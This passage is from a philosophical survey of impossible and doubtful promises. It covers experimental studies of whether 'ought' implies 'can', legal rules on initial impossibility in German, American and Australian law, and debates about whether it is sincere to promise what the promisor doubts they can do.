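Kurthy and colleagues think that most of Buckwalter and Turri's participants did not mean that Walter was still obligated once he could not keep his promise. Walter makes a promise and then has an accident, so "obligated but unable" summarizes the story well. The instruction to choose the statement that "best applies" may also have made the question seem like a reading comprehension test.

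To check this, Kurthy and colleagues gave the airport story to 123 people and changed only the wording of the answers. With the original wording, 88% chose "obligated but unable". When the answer mentioned the inability first, only 47.5% chose it. When people had to choose whether Walter was obligated "even if" he was unable or not obligated "because" he was unable, only 5% said he was obligated.

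In a second study, 43 people answered the original question and were then asked what they had meant. Of the 31 who had said that Walter was obligated and had accepted that he was literally unable to go, 23 said they did not mean that he was still obligated after the accident. One explained that Walter was obligated only until he became unable. Only eight of the 43 clearly held the view that Buckwalter and Turri had attributed to the majority.

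In a new question, Kurthy and colleagues then told participants that there was no correct answer and asked whether, "under these circumstances", the person was still obligated even if unable, or not obligated because unable. In the airport story, 126 of 127 people said that Walter was not obligated. In the other stories, 86% of 86 people said the same about the playground worker, as did 79% of 42 people about the lifeguard and 73% of 41 people about the man at the pond.

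Some of those who disagreed had a different obligation in mind. The one person who thought Walter was still obligated said Walter should send word and find someone to go in his place. Several thought the lifeguard should at least *try* to save both swimmers. These answers are compatible with "ought implies can", because Walter may be able to send a message and the lifeguard can try.

The new question has problems too. Someone who thinks Walter is not obligated because the accident was not his fault must choose the answer that says he is not obligated because he is unable. In the playground story, Kurthy and colleagues also tried leaving out the reasons, and the results barely changed (84% instead of 88%). This is good evidence that the word "because" did not push people into denying the obligation. But it does not show whether they denied it because the man was unable or because he was blameless,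 since nobody in these stories was at fault.

Kurthy and colleagues also did not repeat the story about the man paralysed since birth, and their point about timing does not apply to it. The lifeguard is another awkward case, since she could never have saved both swimmers. Kurthy and colleagues suggest that people who said she had a duty to save both were thinking of what a lifeguard's job normally requires. People may also have been combining two duties into one. Like Anna with her two promises, the lifeguard may owe something to each swimmer without being obliged to save both.

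A similar dispute about timing arose over promisors who are at fault. Cohen describes a follow-up by the philosopher Michael Hannon, who gave people the story in which Adams stays at home on purpose. This time 70% agreed that at 11.45 Adams ought to meet Brown at noon. Hannon then asked them to choose the statement closest to their view, and 58% of those who had agreed chose the statement that Adams ought to *have met* Brown, because he should have left earlier. That leaves at most about 29% of the whole group who thought he was obligated to do the impossible. However, the statement of that view was worded "obligated to do what is now impossible", which sounds like a contradiction and may have put some people off.

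Cohen thinks people gave the first answer because they wanted to blame Adams. To justify blaming him, they look for something he could have done but didn't, and so they think of his obligation to leave on time. Chituc and colleagues had rejected this kind of explanation because of the train story. Cohen replies that Adams is innocent in that story, so the results cannot show how people reason when he is guilty.

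Cohen has the same worry about a study by the philosopher Moti Mizrahi, in which Professor Smith promises to meet a student and then gets locked in a classroom. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave an average of 2.03 to the statement that Smith can keep the promise and 3.64 to the statement that he ought to. The statements began with "taking into consideration all the facts about this case", which could cover the time before he was locked in as well as after.

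### Describing a responsibility and urging someone to act

In *How "Ought" Exceeds but Implies "Can"*, Turri (2017) proposes that both sides are partly right because people use "ought" in two ways. They use it to describe a responsibility, which someone may have even if they cannot fulfil it, and to urge someone to act, which is pointless if that person can't. This is close to Sinnott-Armstrong's view that "ought" suggests "can" mainly when giving advice.

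In Turri's first experiment, 120 people read about Alex, who has promised to deliver a package by 4pm. His sister Julia tells him that he ought to deliver it by then, and adds either that he can only just make it or that he no longer can. Participants rated, out of 7, the claims that she was encouraging him and that she was describing a moral obligation of his. The average rating for encouragement was 5.83 when he could make it and 4.33 when he couldn't, while the rating for describing an obligation did not fall (4.88 and 5.08). But the question was about what Julia was doing, and some participants may have thought that she was describing an obligation without being sure that she was right.

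Turri's second experiment avoids this problem and is the best reply to Kurthy and colleagues. He asked 118 people to draw bars on a timeline from 1pm to 5pm to mark when various statements were true. In one version, Alex has to start driving by 3pm to deliver a document by 4pm. On average, people marked him as able to deliver it on time until about 3.16 and marked encouraging him as worthwhile until about 3.17, but they marked him as responsible for delivering it on time until about 4.09. In a version where he could email the document right up to the deadline, all three bars ended at around 4pm.

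The task was to mark the times, so these people were not confused about timing. Unlike Vranas, they seem to have thought that the responsibility lasts until the deadline. But Turri doesn't mention anything that stops Alex from leaving in time, so participants may have pictured him setting off too late. If so, he is more like the Adams who stayed at home than like Walter. A version in which a landslide blocks the road at 3pm would show whether people also think the responsibility lasts until the deadline when the person is not at fault.

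In a third experiment, with 202 participants, Turri varied whether Julia spoke to Alex or about him, and whether she spoke on the day of the deadline or the day after. On average, people took her to be describing a responsibility in every version. They took her to be encouraging Alex only when she spoke to him on the day of the deadline, and to be blaming him only when she spoke to him the day after.

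### What these answers can show

Across the studies, people rarely blame someone for failing to do what an accident has made impossible. They seem more willing to say that someone still ought to keep a promise if he made himself unable to on purpose. Whether they think someone is still obligated when the inability isn't his fault depends heavily on how researchers ask.

Henne and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that "ought" does not entail "can". If "bachelor" entails "male", people who understand both words will deny that someone is a bachelor once they know that person is not male. Likewise, if "ought" entailed "can", competent speakers would deny that Adams ought to meet Brown once they knew that he couldn't, but many of them do not deny it. Henne and colleagues also find it difficult to see why else the principle that "ought" implies "can" would be true.

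Cohen replies that entailments between concepts need not be obvious, and that defenders of the principle such as Vranas and Zimmerman have said so. This seems right, but a defender who says that ordinary speakers can easily miss the connection should not also argue that the principle must be true because those speakers find it obvious. Buckwalter regards the principle's supposed place in common sense as the main argument for it. The experiments weaken that argument, but they do not affect Vranas's argument that nobody has a reason to do what they cannot do.

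Surveys can show how people use "ought" and "obligated", but people can use these words consistently and still be wrong about what they owe each other. The surveys might matter more if promises bind because of a social practice, since what people expect of promisors would then be part of that practice.

It is also uncertain how widely the results apply, because Buckwalter and Turri, Kurthy and colleagues, and Turri all recruited US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Buckwalter mentions one comparison across languages, by Pascale Willemsen in 2016, which found that both English and German speakers sometimes attribute obligations to people who cannot keep their promises. The English speakers were more willing to blame such people.

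### Promises that were never possible

Many of these stories involve promises, but Walter, Adams, Brown, Professor Smith and Alex could all have kept theirs at first, unlike Paula or Kant's borrower. Their stories are therefore cases of supervening impossibility.

The closest evidence comes from the stories about the man paralysed since birth and the girl whom no human could have reached in time, but the men in those stories had not promised anything. A participant who says that one of them ought to save the girl may mean only that it would be terrible for her to drown. The same participant might not think that a person can become obliged to do something impossible by promising to do it.

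The lunch story gives some reason to expect that people would be harsher on a promisor who knew he could not perform than on one who made an honest mistake. But Adams was at fault for what he did after promising, while the borrower was at fault for making the promise. People might blame the borrower for deceiving the lender without thinking he is obligated to repay.

Researchers could test this by telling participants about promises that were impossible from the start and varying whether the promisor knew. A promise like Paula's would work best, since participants might say Kant's borrower ought to repay only because he has had the lender's money.

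## What an impossible promise can still require

After his accident, Walter cannot drive to the airport, but he may well be able to call Brown and find somebody else to pick him up. So even if "ought implies can" frees Walter from driving there, his promise may still require something else.

### To act, to try or to answer for the result

What an impossible promise requires depends partly on what was promised. If a borrower says "I'll pay you back by June", he most naturally promises to hand over the money. If he cannot do so, "ought implies can" applies directly. But he might have promised only to try. Then he must look for work and put money aside, and if he does so and still has nothing in June, he has kept his promise. Or he might have guaranteed that the lender *will* have her money by June, and that he will answer for it if she doesn't. He can give this guarantee even if he cannot bring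 the result about.

Lawyers in France and other countries whose law descends from Roman law similarly distinguish obligations of means from obligations of result. A doctor normally has an obligation of means to treat a patient carefully, so a patient who gets good care and stays ill has no claim. A carrier has an obligation of result to deliver, so a customer whose parcel never arrives does not have to prove that the carrier was careless. The wording of a contract often leaves it unclear which kind of obligation the parties intended. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, a court also considers the price, how risky the result normally is, and how much the other party can influence it. Even an obligation of result is weaker than a full guarantee, because a carrier can usually escape liability by showing that an overwhelming outside event prevented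 delivery.

In *Lecture VIII* of *The Common Law* (1881), the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes gave a pure example of a guarantee, a promise that it will rain tomorrow. The promisor has no power over the weather, but Holmes thought that he could promise rain just as well as he could promise to pay a hundred dollars, because courts do not generally ask how much control a promisor has over the promised event. By promising, he takes on the risk that it will not rain, and he must pay damages if the day is dry, as he would for failing to deliver a bale of cotton.

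According to Holmes, the promisor can word this promise so that fair weather breaks it, so it need not be short for "I'll pay you if it doesn't rain", which anyone with enough money can keep whatever the weather. Under that wording, money paid to a farmer after a dry day compensates him for the lack of rain but does not give him what the promisor promised.

Holmes went on to treat every contract as the taking of a risk. *Oliver Wendell Holmes's Theory of Contract Law* traces to 1872 his view that, strictly speaking, nobody has a duty to perform a contract, only a duty to pay damages for not performing it. If this were true of all promises, impossible ones would raise no special problem, because no promise would oblige anyone to perform. But it is hard to believe outside commerce. A man who has promised a friend a lift home, and could easily give her one, does not fully meet his obligation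 by giving her the taxi fare. Holmes was writing about law, and he allowed that in morals a promise might oblige people only to do what is within their control. A guarantee seems better understood as an addition that a promise can make to the duty to perform.

### The duties that remain

Suppose that a seller discovers that the painting he sold this morning had burned the night before. He can no longer deliver it, but he may have several residual duties to the buyer:

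- to warn her at once, before she hires a van or turns down another picture
- to ask her to release him, instead of deciding for himself that the deal is off
- to do the nearest possible thing, such as finding her another work by the same artist
- to apologise
- to compensate her

His promise may not be the reason he owes any of this. In *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, a lecture in the Gifford Archives, the British philosopher W. D. Ross, like Grotius, recognised a duty of restitution for injury, separate from the duty to keep promises. On this view, a promise matters here only because it is a very effective way of getting people to rely on something. Someone who misled them by other means would owe them the same.

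Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, trace at least some of these duties to the promise itself. They hold that every valid promise has a point, which is the reason the promisor communicates for doing the promised act for the promisee's sake. Promising strengthens this reason and rules out acting on some of the reasons against it. If the promised act is unavailable but the point favours another act, the promisor must do that instead. So if someone promises to photograph "the present king of France", and the point is to capture French power, he may have to photograph the president. Sometimes the point favours nothing further. If Melody promised to be faithful to Lynn and then ruined their relationship with a long affair, she owes Lynn an apology and perhaps reparation, but she need not stay celibate after they separate.

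The king of France is not a very convincing example, because a sensible listener would take the promise to be about the French head of state, and that promise was never impossible to keep. Kant's borrower is a better example for the account. The purpose of his promise was to get the lender her money back, and if he can raise only part of it, that purpose is still a reason to hand over that part. Paula, who promised her son a château, is a harder case. Giving him a weekend in a French guesthouse would be kind, but few people would think she had to do it.

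### A promisee who has lost nothing

The two explanations give different answers when the promisee is no worse off. Suppose the buyer agreed to pay £500 for the painting and could have resold it for £600. She has not yet paid or turned down anything else when the seller rings, within the hour, to say he cannot deliver it. She is now where she would have been if they had never spoken. If residual duties exist only to repair harm, he owes her nothing more. If they come from the promise, he may owe her the £100 she would have made, or at least some effort to find a similar picture. Calling the £100 a loss does not settle the question, because she has lost it only if she had a right to it, which is the point in dispute.

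Riedener and Schwind's best case for the promise is Nathan, who promises his children that he will give up smoking and then smokes a few cigarettes at a party. He can no longer keep the promise in full. His children are probably none the worse for those few cigarettes, so there is little harm to repair, but he clearly must not go on smoking. One could reply that he really made a long series of promises, one for each cigarette, and can still keep most of them. In that case his example does not help the buyer, because the painting burned and no part of it can be delivered.

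The residual duties probably do not all have the same source. People can owe a warning without having promised anything. If the seller had only mentioned that he planned to sell, and then saw the buyer hiring a van, he would owe the buyer a warning. Riedener and Schwind describe Alice, who promises to meet Brandon for a drink at eight although she knows that a curfew begins a minute later. They think she need not turn up but must tell him about the curfew, because she has led him to expect her.

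Asking for release makes sense only if the promise still binds the promisor in some way. If the seller no longer owes the painting, the buyer can release him only from finding a substitute or from paying her. An apology depends more on fault. A seller who had no way of knowing about the fire can say he is sorry about it, but he has done nothing that needs forgiving. Some failures leave no duty at all. In another of Riedener and Schwind's cases, Norah has promised to return Oscar's book in person by Saturday. If somebody steals it from her on Friday and gives it to Oscar, she has nothing left to do.

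### Two measures of compensation

Compensation could come from either source, but the amount differs. Suppose a lender advances £1,000 in return for a promise of £1,100 in a year, and gives up a safe investment that would have earned her £30. The borrower pays back nothing.

Lawyers measure what he owes her in two main ways. Expectation damages put her where she would be if he had kept the promise, so she gets £1,100. Reliance damages put her where she would be if he had never made it, with her £1,000 and the £30 from the safe investment, so she gets £1,030. A general duty to repair harm can justify the £1,030, but only the promise can justify the other £70.

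The gap can be much wider, as it is for promisees who have given up nothing.

| Promisee | Expectation measure | Reliance measure |
|---|---|---|
| The lender | £1,100 | £1,030 |
| The buyer of the burned painting | £100 | Nothing |
| Paula's son, once she has won her thousand dollars | The price of a château | Nothing |

The reliance measure can also be the higher of the two. If the safe investment would have earned £120, the lender would have been better off without the loan, and reliance damages would come to £1,120. Courts usually refuse to award more than performance would have been worth, since otherwise the borrower would be paying for the lender's bad bargain.

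### Who took the risk?

The main objection to reading every promise as a guarantee is that most people who make promises do not agree to bear every risk. If every promise were a guarantee, a promisor who could not perform would always owe the expectation measure, and Paula would owe her son the price of a château.

Ross made this point in reply to a critic, W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, who had imagined a musician who promises to play at a concert and to send his score, and then falls ill. Ross thought that both promises carried the tacit condition "if I am able to play", so neither binds the musician once he is too ill to play. A person can promise more than this. Ross gave the example of someone who says that he will do a thing "however ill and weak I am", though even that promise, as Ross worded it, ends with "if I can".

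Commercial promises have limits too. Holmes noted that their price generally shows that the parties did not mean to cover exceptional risks. A firm that charges £50 to ship a crate has not charged enough to insure the crate's owner against every catastrophe. Legal systems excuse promisors on similar grounds. Under Swiss law, an obligation ends when circumstances for which the debtor is not responsible make it impossible to perform (Lawbrary, *Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code*). According to Rösler's *Hardship in German Codified Private Law* (2007), German courts went further in the 1920s. They developed a doctrine, now part of the civil code, that gives relief when the circumstances behind a contract change so fundamentally that holding a party to the original duty would be unreasonable.

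A tacit condition is a slightly awkward explanation of these excuses, because people who make promises have usually not thought about fires or illnesses. In the *Great Peace* case (2002, on BAILII), the English Court of Appeal called it unrealistic to ask whether the parties had implicitly agreed on what should happen if a basic assumption proved false. Ross asked whether the promisee would have accepted the condition if the promisor had thought to mention it, so neither of them needed to have considered it beforehand. Holmes would have had judges ask much the same question about a contract.

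Most of these excuses were made for things that go wrong later, and the objection is weaker when performance was impossible from the start. The Court of Appeal observed that when people agree to do something already impossible, it is much more likely that one of them has taken responsibility for the mistake. This seems reasonable, because a seller can check whether he has the goods now, but not whether a fire will destroy them next month. Initial impossibility therefore makes it harder to argue that the promisor must perform, but often easier to hold him answerable when he doesn't.

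A tacit condition does not excuse Kant's borrower either. If he had said "I'll repay you if I'm able" and added that he knew he never would be, the lender would not have lent him the money. Ross refused to count a condition that the promisor makes secretly to himself. Holmes also made an exception to his moral limit on promises when one side does not know the limit and the other misrepresents it.

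### Impossible contracts in law

The Roman maxim that nobody has an obligation to do the impossible applied only to what nobody could do (Faust, 2012, *Impossibility, Initial*). A seller who could not deliver a thing because it belonged to somebody else still had an obligation to the buyer. So the maxim would not have freed Kant's borrower, since somebody with money could repay the loan even if he couldn't.

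Where the maxim did apply, the debtor did not have to perform, but the whole contract was not void. Under Roman law a formal promise to do the impossible was invalid, but a buyer could sometimes still claim what an impossible sale would have been worth to him. Later natural lawyers were stricter and treated the contract as void. They argued that no reasonable person would take on an obligation he could not perform, so someone who appeared to do so could not have meant it.

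Germany followed this reasoning only in part. Until 2002, section 306 of its civil code made a contract void if nobody could perform it. A party who knew or should have known this owed reliance damages. But if only the seller could not deliver, most scholars and the courts held him liable for expectation damages whether or not he was at fault. So although neither buyer would get a painting, a seller whose painting had burned might owe nothing, while a seller whose painting belonged to someone else owed its full value.

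The present rule, section 311a, took effect on 1 January 2002 as part of what iuscomp's *German Civil Code* calls the most sweeping reform since the code came into force in 1900. Under this rule, the contract is valid in both cases, and the seller owes expectation damages if he knew or should have known that he could not perform. Faust points out that the seller never had an obligation to deliver the painting, because delivery was impossible from the start. German courts can thus make the seller pay what delivery would have been worth without holding that he was obliged to do the impossible.

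A seller who had no reason to suspect a fire owes no damages, so this is not quite a guarantee. The reform upheld contracts that had been worthless to buyers, but it ended the strict liability of sellers who could not deliver what others could. The reform also combines two ideas that do not fit together easily. If the seller's fault lies in promising carelessly, one might expect him to pay reliance damages, which undo the effects of the promise. Faust's explanation is that the seller is liable because he did not perform, and that his knowledge only determines whether he has an excuse.

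American law has a similar excuse. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of the case law, a promisor may have no duty to perform if performance was already impracticable when the parties made the contract. "Impracticable" covers extreme difficulty and expense as well as strict impossibility. The excuse applies if the promisor was not at fault and had no reason to know of the fact that made performance impracticable, and if the contract rested on the assumption that no such fact existed. It does not apply if the wording or the circumstances show that the promisor took the risk, for example by giving a guarantee. The table applies these rules to the burned painting, assuming that the seller gave no guarantee.

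| Rule | The seller had no reason to know of the fire | The seller should have known |
|---|---|---|
| Germany before 2002 | Contract void, no damages | Contract void, reliance damages |
| Germany since 2002 | Contract valid, no damages | Contract valid, expectation damages |
| American Restatement | No duty to deliver | The excuse fails, and the seller normally owes expectation damages |

An Australian case comes closer to a guarantee. In *McRae v Commonwealth Disposals Commission* (1951), a government body had invited offers for an oil tanker lying on "the Jourmaund Reef". McRae bought it and fitted out an expensive salvage expedition, but found no tanker because there had never been one. The Commission argued that the contract was void because both sides had made the same mistake. The High Court of Australia rejected that argument and held that the Commission had promised that the tanker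 existed. Nobody could have made that promise true, just as Holmes's promisor could not have made it rain.

*McRae* is ambiguous evidence that people who make impossible promises must answer for the result. The High Court also reasoned that the Commission had no reasonable grounds for its belief that the tanker existed and had deliberately induced McRae to share it. A careful seller might have escaped liability on that reasoning. According to Legal Helpdesk Lawyers' *McRae v Commonwealth Disposals Commission [1951] HCA 79* (1951), McRae recovered what he had spent in reliance on the promise, and the difficulty of assessing damages was no reason to award none. That award is consistent with a guarantee, since a tanker that never existed would have been hard to value, but a general duty to repair harm would have justified it too. The old German rule for sellers who could not deliver other people's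 property is better evidence for the guarantee reading, since it made them pay the full value of the bargain even if they had not been careless.

Some promises are too plainly impossible for courts to enforce. Page, in *The Law Of Contracts*, mentions promises to obtain a unicorn or to touch the sky. He explains that such a promise cannot count as something given in return for the other side's promise, so there is no real exchange. This is compatible with Holmes's example, because it may well rain tomorrow and the parties can agree on who bears the risk that it won't. But two parties cannot sensibly bargain over a risk when both know the outcome, and this may be true of Paula and her son if he is old enough to know what a château costs. What counts as impossible can also change. Page's older sources include a promise to travel from London to Rome in three hours, which is now possible by plane.

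### When the promisor cannot pay compensation either

The seller of the burned painting cannot deliver it, but he can pay damages. Kant's borrower is in a worse position, because if he cannot pay the lender the £1,100 he promised, he cannot pay her £1,100 as compensation either. "Ought implies can" therefore seems to cancel his obligation to compensate her, just as it cancelled his obligation to repay her.

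A debtor who cannot pay is still legally liable. A court can give the lender a judgment against him without asking whether he has the money. As Holmes describes it, the court then has the debtor's property sold to pay the damages. If he owns nothing, the lender may still be able to collect when he later acquires money, unless her claim has expired or he has gone through bankruptcy. A person can be liable in this sense for more than he can pay, because the liability determines what others may take from him and does not require him to do anything impossible.

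His moral position may be much the same. He does not have to pay £1,100 he doesn't have, but he ought to pay her what he can as he gets it, and he ought not to give his savings to his brother to keep them from her. If he finds a week's work and has £50 left after buying food, he should offer it to her.

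## Promising what one doubts one can do

Kant's borrower knows that he will never repay. Most people who make risky promises know only that they might fail, as when they promise to finish a report by Friday, give up smoking or stay faithful to one person for life. If they can in fact do what they promised, "ought implies can" does not release them from the obligation. But they may still have been wrong to make the promise.

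### Insincere or irrational

The philosopher Berislav Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, imagines someone standing before a justice of the peace, about to promise to spend the rest of her life with her spouse. She knows the divorce rate and has no evidence that her marriage differs from other people's. Two plausible principles make trouble for her:

- People should not believe something if they have evidence that it is likely to be false.
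- A promise is sincere only if the promisor believes that she will do what she promises.

If she believes she will stay married, she believes against the evidence, and if she doesn't, her promise is insincere. Either way she seems irresponsible, because she may mislead her spouse.

"Likely" has a weaker meaning here than usual. Someone who thinks a train has a 66% chance of arriving on time should not believe outright that it will. So the dilemma also covers promises that people are more likely than not to keep.

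Marušić argues that a sincere promise requires believing that one will keep it, not just intending to, because "I promise to stay" and "I'll stay, I promise" are the same promise, and nobody can sincerely assert "I'll stay" without believing it. An opponent could answer that "I'll stay", said as a promise, announces a resolution and not a forecast. But it would still be very odd for the promisor to add "though I may well not", so a sincere promise seems to require something more than an intention.

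### Deciding instead of predicting

In *Promising against the Evidence* (2013), Marušić gives up the first principle for actions that are up to the promisor. There, he thinks, her reasons for acting help determine what she can rationally believe she will do. A wedding photographer can only predict from the evidence whether the bride will stay married, but the bride can decide by considering what makes staying worthwhile. Leaving the question to statistics would mean treating something she controls as if it happened to her, which he compares to what the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith.

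He gave a fuller example in an interview with Marshall, *evidence agency and bad faith*. A runner has an 80% chance of winning a place in a marathon by lottery and, if she gets one, an 80% chance of running it. She cannot decide to win the lottery, so she can only decide to run if she gets a place. But it makes no sense for her to decide to run on condition that she runs. She should treat the risk of giving up as information about how difficult the marathon will be. That risk gives her a reason to train hard, and perhaps to ask whether the race is worth the effort, but not to leave open whether she will run.

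A vow of lifelong fidelity is a better test than a promise to stay together, because whether she stays faithful is up to the promisor, whereas a spouse may leave or die. She may face strong temptation, but giving in would be her own act and does not count as inability on Vranas's test. On Marušić's view, if she has good enough reasons to be faithful, she can therefore rationally believe that she will be and can sincerely promise it.

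This fits how people regard such vows, since few would like their partner to consult divorce statistics before answering. It is less clear what the partner should believe, because he has the same statistics and does not control what she does. Marušić answers that people who are close do not normally treat each other as objects of prediction, and that the partner can take her at her word if she is trustworthy. But it is hard to see how the partner could judge her trustworthiness without considering her past behavior, which is evidence about what she will do.

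### Promising to try

The obvious way out of the dilemma is to promise less. A best-efforts promise, like a lawyer's obligation of means, commits the promisor only to trying. Marušić thinks this achieves little when the only threat to keeping the promise is temptation. If trying to be faithful means resisting temptation, it is as difficult as being faithful, and if it doesn't, the promise is hardly worth having.

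*Promising to Try* (D'Cruz and Kalef 2015) defends promises to try with a series of cases. A young girl asks her mother, an Olympic luger, to promise to win the gold medal. The mother says she can promise only to try. She is fully committed, but she cannot control how fast her rivals go. In another case, a friend with an unreliable car does well to promise only to try to meet a traveller at the station, because the traveller then knows to think about taxis.

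In other cases the promise may fail because of the promisor. A child at confession promises to try never to lie again, knowing that nobody manages this completely. A piano student whose teacher wants her to promise three hours of practice a day promises to try, because she has only so much willpower and cannot list everything that might reasonably come first, such as a chemistry exam. D'Cruz and Kalef think both are being honest about their limits. They contrast the child and the student with a car salesman who takes a deposit on Friday and promises to "try" to hold the car until Monday. Only a better offer is likely to stop him, so his promise is a dishonest way of telling the customer to hurry.

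Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, replies that a promise to try is always wrong when the act is entirely up to the promisor, because it presents a possible choice as a matter of circumstance. He thinks it is often wrong even when the act is only partly up to the promisor. Someone who promises to try to come to a party, without saying what might keep her away, in effect reserves the right not to come. He adds that such promises sometimes place an undue burden on the promisee.

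This objection does not apply to the luger and the friend with the car if they are open about what could stop them. Marušić allows that someone whose train may be late can promise to try to arrive by two. The salesman commits the fault Marušić describes, as D'Cruz and Kalef would agree. The dispute is about the child and the piano student. If the student tells her teacher that her schoolwork will sometimes come first, she leaves herself a choice but does not hide it. This suggests that the fault is vagueness about what might prevent success, and that a promise to try can avoid it.

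Promising only to try is harder to defend when the promise is one of fidelity, because "I'll try to be faithful" makes an affair sound like an accident. D'Cruz and Kalef discuss a woman whose lover is leaving for war and wants her to promise to wait. They accept that romantic love may leave no room for qualifications, but ask what more he could fairly want than her utmost effort. Perhaps he wants to rule out the excuse that she tried, or to hear that she thinks she can wait. They think she may promise outright if she has a plan, or knows something about the relationship, that sets her apart from the many people who fail, because her promise then does not go against the evidence. Otherwise, she should not invite him to rely on her.

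### May people count their own weakness?

D'Cruz and Kalef make the same point with the example of Professor Procrastinate, who is considering whether to promise an editor a book review despite his dismal record of finishing things. They report Marušić's view that the professor may promise if he takes his record seriously when planning the work and so makes it credible that he will finish, even if the evidence as a whole still suggests he won't. They think this standard is too low. The review's importance gives him good reason to resolve to write it, but if he promises and fails, an editor who made no other arrangements could fairly blame him for having promised.

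Someone could object that the professor is wrong to let his own laziness decide the matter. Schwenkler and Bierson, in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, discuss when such reasoning is acceptable, using two cases from the philosopher Stephen White. A friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret, expecting him to keep it. Pierre cannot justify revealing it today, when he would gain from doing so, by saying that he is bound to let it slip eventually. But someone who is usually cruel to his mother on the telephone may sensibly send her a card on Mother's Day instead of calling. Schwenkler and Bierson explain that people can take their own weakness into account when it threatens a bad result they could avoid, but cannot use it to treat an obligation as one more result to weigh.

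On this view, the professor may decline to promise because he expects to procrastinate, since he owes the editor nothing yet. Once he has promised, he is more like Pierre, and the fact that he would probably abandon the review later does not permit him to abandon it now. Schwenkler and Bierson also object that Marušić's account sometimes lets people consider others' faults but not their own. It would be strange if the editor could pass over the professor because of his record but he could not turn her down for the same reason.

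### Doubting events and doubting oneself

In *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, Liberman (2019) proposes four conditions that a promise must meet to be permissible:

- The promised act, and the means the promisor plans to use, must be morally permissible.
- The promise must not deceive anyone, so the promisor must intend to perform.
- The promisor must make it in good faith, with a commitment strong enough to survive a better offer or a change of mood.
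- The promisor must have a realistic view of her abilities, and must blamelessly believe that she will be able to perform.

These are conditions for making a promise, and Liberman assumes that a promise can bind even if it was wrong to make it. She says that whether someone in doubt can meet the conditions depends on where the doubt comes from.

In Liberman's example, a farmer named MacDonald promises to give his daughter the farm within a few years. In one version, the government may seize the land for a motorway. MacDonald can still be wholly committed to giving her the farm, and if she knows about the motorway, he does not deceive her. In the other version, his friends mock him for leaving a farm to a woman, and he knows that he may give in and leave it to his son. Liberman thinks this promise is impermissible. If he were committed enough, he would not worry so much about what his friends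 say. And if he is somehow fully committed while expecting to give in, he is being unrealistic about himself.

Liberman and Marušić thus make nearly the same distinction but treat doubts about one's own resolve in opposite ways. Marušić thinks these doubts need not stop anyone from promising, while Liberman thinks they are the ones that should. Her argument that worry shows weak commitment is not very convincing, since a man who has given in to his friends before may worry precisely because the promise matters to him. The argument from realism is stronger because it depends only on his having good reason to expect that he will fail, not on what his worry reveals about his commitment.

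Campaign promises often involve both kinds of doubt. A candidate who promises to cancel student debt needs the votes of other legislators. Voters may already understand this, and if they don't, she can tell them. A candidate who promises to refuse corporate donations needs nobody's help, but she may doubt that she would hold out if her re-election depended on the money. Liberman suspects that many campaign promises are subject to doubts like hers, and concludes that it is wrong to make them, other things being equal, because the voters keep their side of the bargain by electing her while she expects that she may not keep hers. But Liberman allows that politicians should perhaps make such promises anyway, because voters can then hold them to what they promised.

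Liberman's main advice is to remove the doubt before promising. In 2008 Carmen Trutanich, a candidate for City Attorney of Los Angeles, promised not to run for higher office during his term. He said that if he did, he would take out a full-page newspaper advertisement calling himself a liar. He ran for district attorney in 2012 and never placed the advertisement. Liberman suggests that he could have paid the newspaper in advance and authorised it to print the advertisement if he ran. That would have given him a stronger reason to keep his word and voters a better reason to believe him.

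### Whether a promisor has to know

Brinkerhoff (2021), in *The Promising Puzzle*, keeps both principles that created the dilemma. She argues that it is always morally problematic to promise against the evidence, but that people often have better evidence than the failure rate suggests. Someone who knows only the divorce rate should not promise to stay, but almost everyone about to marry knows more than that. However, people judge this sort of evidence badly. D'Cruz and Kalef warn of wishful thinking, and Liberman warns of people's tendency to believe they are better than average.

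In *Moorean Promises*, Beddor argues for a stricter standard, that people should promise to do something only if they know they will do it. He starts from the absurdity of saying "I promise to walk your dog, but I don't know whether I will." Speakers of Vietnamese, Afrikaans, Serbian, Mandarin and Japanese find the equivalent sentences just as bad. By contrast, it is not odd to *intend* to finish some work by Friday while admitting that one may not manage it.

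Beddor accepts that a smoker may have a good reason to promise to quit, since promising could help him succeed. He compares this to being offered a million dollars to say it will rain tomorrow. The money is a reason to say it, but the speaker still asserts something he does not know.

His evidence is about which sentences sound wrong, and one of his defences is that breaking the rule need not be a moral failing. The rule also fits guarantees poorly. In Holmes's example, someone promises that it will rain tomorrow, and neither party knows whether it will. The promisor does nothing wrong if both understand this and he can pay compensation should it stay dry.

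Beddor also considers Jesse, whose mother wants to know when he will arrive for the holidays. His flight is due at five, but the airline is often late. Beddor thinks Jesse should not promise to arrive by five, but could promise to take a flight scheduled to arrive then. For readers who disagree, Beddor offers a weaker rule, that people should promise to do something only if they know that, *unless something excuses them*, they will do it. Under this rule, Jesse could promise to arrive by five if a delayed flight is a good excuse.

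### When the ability is missing

Suppose a translator is considering promising a client an English translation of a Japanese patent by Friday. He may doubt that he will finish because the client is slow to send documents, because he puts work off, or because his Japanese may not be good enough, which he can't change by Friday however determined he is.

| | The client may send it late | He may put it off | His Japanese may be too weak |
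|---|---|---|---|
| Marušić | He can promise on condition that it arrives | He can promise outright if he takes the difficulty seriously | He cannot settle the matter by deciding, but may promise to try |
| D'Cruz and Kalef | He should promise to try if the risk is significant | He should promise to try unless he has a plan that makes success likely | He should promise to try |
| Liberman | He can promise if the client understands the risk | He should not promise until he has removed the doubt | He can promise only if he reasonably believes he is able |
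| Brinkerhoff | He needs evidence that he will finish | The same | The same |
| Beddor | He needs to know that he will finish | The same | The same |

They disagree much more about the translator's procrastination than about his Japanese. Marušić says that what is impossible is not up to us, so nobody can commit to doing it. Good reasons for wanting the job cannot make up for words the translator doesn't know. He would be fooling himself if he let the importance of success convince him that he would succeed. Marušić's solution therefore helps people who doubt their resolve but not people who doubt their ability. A longer deadline could change this, since a translator with three years could decide to study Japanese.

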